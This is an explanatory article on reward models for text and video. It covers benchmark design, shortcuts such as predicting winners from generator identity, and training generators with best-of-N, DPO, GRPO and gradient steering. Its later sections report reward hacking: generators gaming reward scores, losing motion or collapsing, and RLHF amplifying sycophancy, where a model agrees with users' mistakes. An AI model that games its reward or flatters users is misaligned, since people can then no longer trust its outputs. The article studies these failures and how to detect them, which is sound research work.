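RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, is a widely used test for text. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties group, each case has a prompt, one good answer and three worse ones, written by several language models. The reward model has to give the good answer the highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

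*EnGRICH* (2026) leaves out the ties group and averages the accuracies of the other five groups without weighting them by size. Those groups range from 160 cases for instruction following to 495 for focus, so one instruction-following case counts about three times as much as one focus case.

*Skill-RM* (2026), from June 2026, gives these scores for three text reward models that output a single number:

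| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |

Ignoring the ties group, a model that picks the best of four answers 84% of the time would have a pairwise accuracy between 84% and about 95%. The low end applies if it ranks all three worse answers above the good one whenever it fails, and the high end if it ranks only one above it. The best video reward models get 70% to 80% on human-labelled pairs. The gap doesn't show that video models are worse by that much, because many text cases have an answer that researchers can check, such as the result of a calculation, while the video labels contain more disagreement about taste.

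Researchers have also built tests for particular kinds of text, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for legal answers and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for research reports.

### The main video tests

VideoGen-RewardBench is the largest of the three main video tests. Liu and colleagues took 4,923 clips that another team had made with 12 generators for 420 prompts. They formed 26,457 pairs, about 63 of the 66 possible pairs per prompt, and hired people to compare each pair on visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall quality. Each clip appears in about 11 pairs, so the results are less certain than they would be with the same number of unrelated pairs, and a difference of one point between two models may mean little.

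GenAI-Bench has 1,891 pairs of short, mostly older clips from 10 generators, with one overall label per pair. People called about a third of the pairs ties, compared with about a fifth on VideoGen-RewardBench.

MJ-Bench-Video gives the least certain results because Li and colleagues used just 116 of its pairs. With so few pairs, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of almost nine points.

Li and colleagues tested nine reward models on VideoGen-RewardBench, and UnifiedReward-2.0 scored highest, with 77.5%. On GenAI-Bench, the related UnifiedReward-Flex scored highest, with 80.8%. Wang and colleagues, who developed UnifiedReward-Flex, report 82.5% for it on GenAI-Bench and 72.0% on MJ-Bench-Video. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues measured GenRM-Flow's pairwise accuracy on a separate held-out set, so their results are hard to compare with these.

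Scores for similar models can also differ sharply between papers. Tang and colleagues report that UnifiedReward scores 56.4% for text alignment and 39.4% for visual quality on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding human ties. The 77.5% result used a different version and different labels, which may explain part of the gap. The visual quality score is also well below 50%, which suggests that the model's own ties may have counted as errors.

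### Predicting the winner without watching

Li and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the identities of the two generators that made the clips in a pair. They split each benchmark into five parts. For each pair in one part, the predictor chose the clip from whichever generator had won more often against the other in the remaining four parts. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

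| Benchmark | Generators | Predictor that knows only the generators | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0, four dimensions | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

On VideoGen-RewardBench, the predictor beat VideoReward and practically equalled the best reward model, without using the prompt or a single frame.

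This works because every pair compares two different generators, and the generators differ greatly in quality. Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons on VideoGen-RewardBench, while EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. Twelve generators form 66 combinations, so the predictor needs only a list of 66 favourites. Each combination has about 320 pairs with a winner, which is plenty to identify its favourite. The predictor's 77.4% accuracy is the average rate at which these favourites win.

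A reward model could get a similar score by learning to recognise generators from their typical colours, resolution or motion. But better generators make better clips, so a model that judged every clip on its merits would also favour Kling 1.5, and you can't tell from overall accuracy which of the two a model is doing.

One way to test whether a reward model judges the clips or only recognises their generators would be to report its accuracy on upsets, the roughly 23% of pairs in which the weaker generator made the better clip. A model that only recognised generators would get nearly all of these wrong. But upsets probably contain more labelling mistakes than other pairs, so even a good model would do worse on them.

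The predictor would be useless for choosing between two clips from the same generator. It also needs human labels for each combination of generators, so it can't make predictions for a new combination.

Length, formatting and polished style are similar shortcuts in text. If people usually prefer the longer answer, a reward model can score well by favouring length. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a check on whether a model still finds the better answer when length, formatting and style vary. Each case has three better answers and three worse ones, and each set contains a short answer, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with headings and lists. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the difference in content can be small, such as an error the researchers inserted on purpose. A model that relies on appearance will fail when a short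 correct answer is compared with a long, neatly formatted one that contains an error.

### Testing one fault at a time

IsoVRBench does something similar for video. Each of its 8,000 pairs has an original clip and a version that the researchers made worse in one of eight ways, with 1,000 pairs for each way. In the table, ties count as errors, and "Middle model" is the median of the nine reward models.

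| The worse clip | Best reward model | Its accuracy | Middle model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its segments in the wrong order | VideoReward | 60.8% | 47.7% | 100% |
| Stutters | VideoReward | 71.6% | 39.8% | 93% |
| Has new motion between kept frames | VideoReward | 84.7% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Misses one detail of the prompt | UnifiedReward-Flex | 78.9% | 66.2% | 98% |
| Had 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | VideoScore | 80.5% | 76.8% | 84% |
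| Comes from a weaker generator, same first frame | VideoScore v1.1 | 76.3% | 69.2% | 98% |
| Comes from the same weaker generator, prompt only | PickScore | 89.6% | 82.4% | 98% |
| Comes from the weakest generator | UnifiedReward-Flex | 81.6% | 72.9% | 100% |

VideoReward had the best average, 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. The models did worst when the researchers only rearranged or repeated frames, because each frame then looks as good as before. On shuffled clips, six of the nine reward models did no better than guessing. Two general vision-language models, GPT-4.1 (58.9%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (57.1%), did slightly better than most, so training as a reward model did not cause the weakness.

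These accuracies depend on how badly the researchers damaged the clips. When they used 16 denoising steps for the worse clip instead of 8, eight of the nine models lost between 7 and 14 points. A model's higher accuracy on text alignment than on motion is therefore little reason to conclude that it judges text alignment better. Comparing different models on the same fault is safer.

### Whether the usual rankings predict these results

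A developer might choose the reward model with the best score on a published benchmark. Li and colleagues checked whether models that rank higher on such a benchmark are also better at detecting events in the wrong order. The next table excludes ties, so its figures for shuffled order differ slightly from those above.

| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | Shuffled order |
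|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 77.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 74.5% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 48.5% |
| VideoReward | 73.2% | 69.9% | 50.6% | 61.0% |
| VisionReward | 69.0% | 73.8% | 63.3% | 47.4% |
| VideoScore2 | 67.7% | 68.5% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 62.6% | 74.1% | 57.4% | 45.0% |
| VideoScore | 61.1% | 70.4% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 57.4% | 71.5% | 66.2% | 57.9% |
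| LiFT | 56.8% | 50.7% | 58.9% | 43.0% |

VideoReward ranks first on the shuffled-order test but third, seventh and last on three published benchmarks. The rank correlations between those benchmarks and the shuffled-order test are 0.15, −0.15 and 0.09, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Two other benchmarks, which test whether a model can match a video to the right caption, were designed to measure understanding of time, but their correlations with the shuffled-order test are only 0.37 and 0.28.

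GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as the IsoVRBench pairs in which the worse clip was made from the prompt alone by the 5-billion-parameter generator. This suggests that GenAI-Bench mainly measures how well a reward model tells strong generators from weak ones.

With only nine reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the data can't rule out a moderate relation between the published benchmarks and the shuffled-order test. However, both UnifiedReward models ranked high on the benchmarks and were close to guessing on shuffled clips, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that a model can detect shuffling. VideoGen-RewardBench was more informative about stuttering, with a correlation of 0.73 with that test.

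The human results are also uncertain, because people rated only 45 pairs for each kind of fault. Where they got all 45 right, their true accuracy could be as low as about 92%, which is still far above the models' accuracy on clips with shuffled order. On clips with fewer denoising steps, people scored 84%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so the best model, at 80.5%, may be just as good. All the original clips also came from one generator, Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, and the models might do better or worse on clips from others.

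### A checklist for developers

- Include generators that are absent from the training data, and keep training pairs out of the test. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found 326 test pairs that overlapped with the training data of some models. Those models scored 80% on them, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data. Their lead disappeared on the other pairs.

- Include pairs in which both clips come from the same generator, and report them separately. A model that only recognises generators would have to guess on these.

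- Report accuracy for each dimension. On the 760 human-labelled pairs of the WorldReward study, Wang and colleagues found that VideoReward agreed with people 61% of the time on appearance but only 40% on motion, with ties as a third possible answer. An average of about 51% would hide the difference.

- Swap the positions of the two outputs if the model sees both at once. When Tang and colleagues did this with a general vision-language model, its choice changed in 79% of 48 pairs, or 56% when they gave it a rubric. A model that changes its choice is right in only one of the two orders, so even with the rubric its average accuracy could be no higher than 72%. *LegalRewardBench* tests both orders and averages the results. Models that score each output separately don't need this check.

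- State how ties count, how often people and the model tied, and what random scores would get. Say also whether the scores are written digits or averages over digit probabilities, since written digits tie far more often.

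## Training a generator against the reward model

Developers can use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs, label pairs for DPO, score groups of outputs for GRPO, or steer a clip during generation using the gradient of the score. All these methods favour outputs that the reward model overrates as well as outputs that are really good. If training continues long enough, the generator can end up producing mostly overrated outputs.

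### Picking the best of several outputs

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged. A developer generates N outputs for a prompt, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. When N is five, that output scores higher, on average, than 83% of what the generator produces for the prompt. The method needs only scores, so it works the same way for text and video.

*VideoScore2* (2025) tests best-of-five selection with six video generators and 500 prompts. On VBench, the clips that the reward model scored highest consistently beat clips picked at random. The researchers left out very strong generators to make the effect easier to see, so those generators may gain less.

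The method is expensive for video because developers normally have to finish every clip before scoring it, unless they choose among unfinished clips, as Wu and colleagues did with PRISM. At the prices in the earlier budgets, five long text answers cost about 5 cents and five five-second clips cost $3.75. The developer pays this for every request but pays to train a generator only once.

### Labelling pairs for DPO

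DPO trains the generator on pairs with a known winner. Annotators can pick the winners, but a reward model can do so for pairs that nobody has watched. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, had the generator Wan2.1 make four clips per prompt, then paired the clip that their reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They trained on 10,000 pairs using eight A100 GPUs.

The training uses the Bradley-Terry loss but takes each output's score from the generator itself:

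score = β × log(probability under the trained generator / probability under the original)

A text generator can compute both probabilities from its tokens. Suppose training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, and β is 0.1. The gap between the scores is then 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14. With a smaller β, the generator has to move further from the original to reach the same gap, so a large β acts as a strong penalty on moving away.

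Video generators don't provide these probabilities, so developers use β times the difference in prediction errors instead. Fu and colleagues use the same quantity as a score in GenRM-Flow.

### Scoring groups for GRPO

In GRPO, the generator makes new outputs throughout training. It produces a group of outputs for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and each output gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

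Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average score also removes any constant that the reward model adds to the score of every output for a prompt.

Training a text generator adjusts the probability of each token in its answer. A video generator has no token probabilities, and its usual sampler always makes the same clip from the same starting noise. Lian and colleagues therefore used a version of GRPO that adds fresh noise at each denoising step, so that each step has a probability that training can adjust.

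Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, object that this is slow and pulls the generator towards noisy intermediate clips instead of the finished one. Their method adds noise to each finished clip and trains the generator to remove it, with a positive weight for high-scoring clips and a negative weight for low-scoring ones. It requires no probabilities and works with faster samplers.

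Generating a group of videos for each prompt takes a lot of computing. For the IsoVRBench study, Li and colleagues used 128 H200 GPUs in each run to train Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a generator with 5 billion parameters. They had 12,303 prompts and generated eight videos per prompt. Each video had 121 frames at 704 by 1280 pixels and took 30 denoising steps, so one pass through the prompts would require 98,424 videos and almost 3 million denoising steps.

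Lian and colleagues trained a larger generator on 40 H800 GPUs. They also made eight clips per prompt, but each had only 32 frames at 480 by 480 pixels and took 16 steps. Each clip therefore needed about 28 times less computation, estimated as pixels times steps and ignoring the generator's size. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) suggests reusing clips from earlier in training to reduce computation.

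### Following the reward's gradient

Pixel values change smoothly, so developers can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the reward model's score. They can then trace that effect back through the decoder, which turns the compressed clip into pixels, to the generator's weights. This tells developers how to change a clip to raise its score, which they couldn't learn from the score alone. They can't adjust a text answer in the same way, because words are discrete and nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

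The main obstacle is memory. Liu and colleagues note that, without special engineering, combining a large video decoder with a reward model built on a vision-language model takes more memory than existing GPU setups have. Reward models that score the compressed clip directly don't need the decoder. Cheng and colleagues use such a model to train a generator that needs only one to four denoising steps.

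The gradient can also steer a single clip without any training. At each denoising step, Liu and colleagues adjust the direction that the generator predicts:

new direction = direction − w × t/(1 − t) × gradient of the score

Here t is the share of noise in the clip and w is the strength of the steering. The factor t/(1 − t) is 9 when the clip is 90% noise and 0.11 when it is 10% noise, so the steering is strongest early in generation. The reward model must therefore be able to score noisy clips. According to VideoReward's scores, steering for motion quality beat the unsteered generator 75% of the time with a reward model trained on noisy clips, but only 39% of the time with one trained only on clean clips.

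Users can choose which dimensions to steer for. Videos steered for text alignment alone won 70% of comparisons on text alignment and 46% on motion quality. Videos steered equally for visual and motion quality won 86% and 93% on those two dimensions, but only 27% on text alignment.

### Reward hacking in text and video

Suppose a reward model gives far too high a score to one kind of faulty output, which the generator makes once in 1,000 tries. Picking the highest-scoring of eight outputs (best-of-8) selects a faulty one less than 1% of the time. But a generator trained on the scores can learn to make it every time.

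Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this process for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human annotators and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a text generator harder against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to the generator moving towards outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

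According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models for text have favoured longer answers regardless of their content since the first language models were trained against them, and training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. The paper cites Bu and colleagues (2025) on two remedies for this bias: balancing the lengths in the training data and separating length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

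Training can also amplify a reward model's preference for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares a reward model's scores for answers that agree with a user's mistake and answers that correct it. If the agreeing answers score higher, training makes the generator agree more often. *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists sycophancy among the biases that remain unsolved.

Reward hacking can happen especially fast in video when the generator follows the gradient of a reward model that scores compressed clips. According to Su and colleagues, this is because tiny changes to the compressed values can raise the score, no decoder stands between those values and the reward model, and the gradient has a short path back to the generator. When they trained Wan2.1 this way, the videos blurred around step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

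### How the penalty changed VideoReward's results

Liu and colleagues relabelled their training pairs using the average of VideoReward's three scores, then trained a generator with DPO. They made clips with the original and the trained generator from the same prompts and random seeds. The first three columns of the table show how often VideoReward scored the trained generator's clip higher, so 50% means no change. The last column is a quality score from VBench, which uses other prompts and doesn't depend on VideoReward.

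| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 84.4 |
| Imitating the winning clips | 61% | 76% | 46% | 83.1 |
| DPO, penalty varies with noise | 88% | 91% | 28% | 81.5 |
| DPO, constant penalty | 91% | 81% | 68% | 84.2 |

The two DPO versions differ only in β. The researchers adapted a version of DPO for generators that predict noise to their own generator, which predicts a direction. The conversion multiplies β by (1 − t)², where t is again the share of noise. This leaves 81% of the penalty at t = 0.1, 25% at t = 0.5 and 1% at t = 0.9. On a clip that is 90% noise, the generator's predictions therefore have to improve 100 times as much as with the full penalty to produce the same score gap, so training can move them far from the original. The other version keeps β constant, which removes this difference between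 noise levels.

The noisiest steps largely determine a clip's layout and movement, so large changes there could produce a sharp, smooth clip of the wrong thing. That would fit the drop in text alignment, but the explanation is incomplete because a smaller β also weakens each training step. Liu and colleagues write that the varying penalty makes the generator overfit at high noise levels, which makes it vulnerable to reward hacking. They also think it makes training uneven, since the same weights handle every noise level. The problem doesn't seem to be just a trade-off between dimensions, because the varying penalty still did worse when they trained on text alignment alone. It won 56% of comparisons on that dimension, while the constant penalty won 65%.

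VideoReward's scores determined both the training labels and the win rates, so a 91% win rate shows that the generator learned to raise those scores, but not that people like the videos. On VBench's prompts, VideoReward scored the constant-penalty version higher on visual quality than the generator before training 93% of the time, but VBench's quality score fell slightly. With the varying penalty, VideoReward scored the new clips higher 88% of the time on the same prompts, while VBench's quality score fell by almost three points.

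This makes the human study important. Two annotators compared each pair of clips, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed that the constant-penalty version improved on the original generator. The study didn't include the varying-penalty version, so we don't know how bad its videos looked to people. The constant penalty doesn't remove the risk entirely. Liu and colleagues found that too much DPO training badly damaged video quality, and limited it by training only a small set of added weights.

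### Generators that stop moving

If annotators favour clean, static clips, training can pass this bias on to the generator. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on the generator VideoCrafter2. VideoDPO, an existing method that labels pairs automatically, raised the overall VBench score from 80.4 to 81.9 but lowered the motion score from 42.5 to 32.6.

Their correction changes the weight of the winning and losing clips in the DPO loss. For each pair, they take the winner's motion score minus the loser's, adding together the differences for objects and for the camera:

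winner's weight = 0.5 + 1 / (1 + exp(−difference))

loser's weight = 2 − winner's weight

If the two clips score equally on motion, both weights are 1. If the winner scores 2 points lower, its weight drops to 0.62 and the loser's rises to 1.38. The generator then learns less from the winner, but it also learns more strongly to avoid the loser, which has more motion. This second effect seems to work against the purpose of the weighting, but the motion score still ended at 43.3, slightly above the original. The overall score rose to 84.0.

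Yang and colleagues also used a different reward model from VideoDPO's, so the new weights may not explain the whole difference. The motion score was 40.6 with only object motion in the formula and 38.7 with only camera motion, which suggests that both parts help. People who compared 100 groups of videos preferred the corrected generator's videos to VideoDPO's for motion, for visual quality and overall.

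Other researchers have found the same loss of motion with different training methods. On edited videos, Li and colleagues (not the team behind IsoVRBench) found that training a generator on a reward model's scores cut motion by 61% while improving the match with the text. Replacing that reward with their motion-aware one kept motion near its original level. Choi and colleagues found that rewards for preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos, and they added a separate reward for movement.

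Scoring motion quality doesn't necessarily prevent the generator from producing less motion, because slow movement can be smooth. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports that the amount of motion falls even when the reward includes motion quality, and adds outside videos to the training as examples of what the generator should make.

Su and colleagues slowed the collapse of their generator by also training it on real videos. Over 1,000 steps, its reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but its motion score fell from 68 to 28 and its image quality from 67.9 to 64.2. They then updated the reward model throughout training, using the generator's latest clips along with good and bad real videos. After 600 steps, the motion score was 87, but image quality was still only 64.4. *SHIFT* (2026) also updates the reward model during training, and lists penalties for moving too far from the original generator as another way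 to limit reward hacking.

### SoliReward's evidence

Lian and colleagues designed SoliReward's loss to keep the scores of passing clips close together, which might reduce reward hacking. For example, suppose that in a GRPO group of eight clips, four fail and score 0, three pass and score 3, and one passes but scores 9 because of some irrelevant feature. The last clip's advantage is 2.32, nine times the 0.26 of each of the other passing clips, so training mostly reinforces the irrelevant feature. If that clip scored 4 instead, its advantage would be 1.44 and the others' 0.83.

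The researchers found the same pattern in training, where the top clips had smaller advantages under their loss. They then trained HunyuanVideo with several reward models. The table shows the results on two automatic measures. Human fidelity, from VBench-2.0, averages scores for people's anatomy, clothes and identity.

| Reward used in training | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | VideoReward's motion score |
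|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward, motion only | – | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| SoliReward with plain Bradley-Terry | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward with Rao-Kupper | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward with its own loss | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The three versions of SoliReward have almost the same accuracy but lead to noticeably different generators. Training a generator on SoliReward raised VideoReward's motion score more than training on that score directly. With a different way of producing the reward score, the new loss also raised human fidelity, from 0.867 to 0.886.

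This is indirect evidence of less hacking, because both measures are automatic. Most of the gain in human fidelity over plain Bradley-Terry came from the identity score, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860. The anatomy score, which is closest to the deformities that SoliReward learned to detect, stayed at about 0.92. A face is easier to keep consistent when a person barely moves, so it would help to know how much motion the clips contained.

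### Generators trained on constructed or human labels

The IsoVRBench study tested whether constructed pairs could replace human labels in training a reward model that is then used to train a generator. Li and colleagues trained the same generator three times with GRPO, changing only the reward model, which had been trained on constructed pairs, human labels or both. People then compared the three generators' videos without knowing which generator had made each one.

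| Labels behind the reward model | Comparisons won | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs | 55.4% | 49.8 |
| Both | 51.2% | 51.5 |
| Human labels only | 43.3% | 49.0 |
| Original generator | not tested | 47.3 |

The generator based only on human labels lost to both others, winning 43.8% of its comparisons with the constructed-label version and 42.9% with the one based on both kinds of label. Agreement among raters was low, and each pairing had only 240 votes on 80 prompts. The margin of error for each pairing is between seven and eight points, so chance could explain either result on its own. The constructed labels did not produce an obviously worse generator. People never compared the trained generators with the original, so the study doesn't show whether they would see any improvement from the training.

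The benchmark result also depends heavily on two of the 18 dimensions that VBench-2.0 averages. The generator trained with both sources leads the one trained with human labels by 2.5 points overall. On consistency between camera views, it scores 70.0 against 33.4, and without that dimension its lead would shrink to about 0.6 points. It also leads by almost 17 points on diversity, which is based on just ten videos. If both dimensions were excluded, it would trail slightly.

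Lower scores on some of the other dimensions may be early signs of reward hacking. All three trained generators scored below the original on physical mechanics, plausible motion and the order of movements. On the order of movements, the generator trained with both sources scored 13.8, compared with 19.9 for the original, even though its reward model was the best at detecting shuffled clips. Each dimension had between 57 and 181 videos, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

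### Signs of hacking and human checks

Developers can't detect reward hacking from a rising reward, so they need measures that aren't used in training. For video, they should track the amount of motion, image quality and each of the reward model's dimensions separately. For text, they can track answer length and how often the generator accepts a user's wrong suggestion.

Developers can get a warning from the reward model's own scores if they also score real videos. In the 1,000-step run by Su and colleagues, generated clips scored 0.12 above real ones before training and 0.24 above them at the end. The generated clips also became more alike, and their spread in the reward model's features fell from 1.16 to 0.74 times that of real videos.

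People then need to compare clips from the trained generator and the original, made with the same prompts and starting noise, without knowing which is which. They should rate the amount of movement separately, because they can prefer a clean, static clip overall. For text, the test should include long answers with little content and questions where the user suggests something false. Raters need to know the right answers to those questions, or they too may prefer the reply that agrees with the user.

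About 400 independent judgements are enough to measure a preference to within five percentage points. At the earlier estimate of 65 seconds per pair of five-second clips, collecting them takes a little over seven hours, which costs little compared with a run on 128 GPUs.

Developers also need to look at samples during training, since a generator can collapse within 100 steps. Li and colleagues made videos for 512 held-out prompts every 50 steps, but blurring was visible well before step 50 in the fastest collapse Su and colleagues saw. Watching a few clips every ten steps or so would catch that kind of failure. If the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer clips, developers can return to the last saved version that people preferred.
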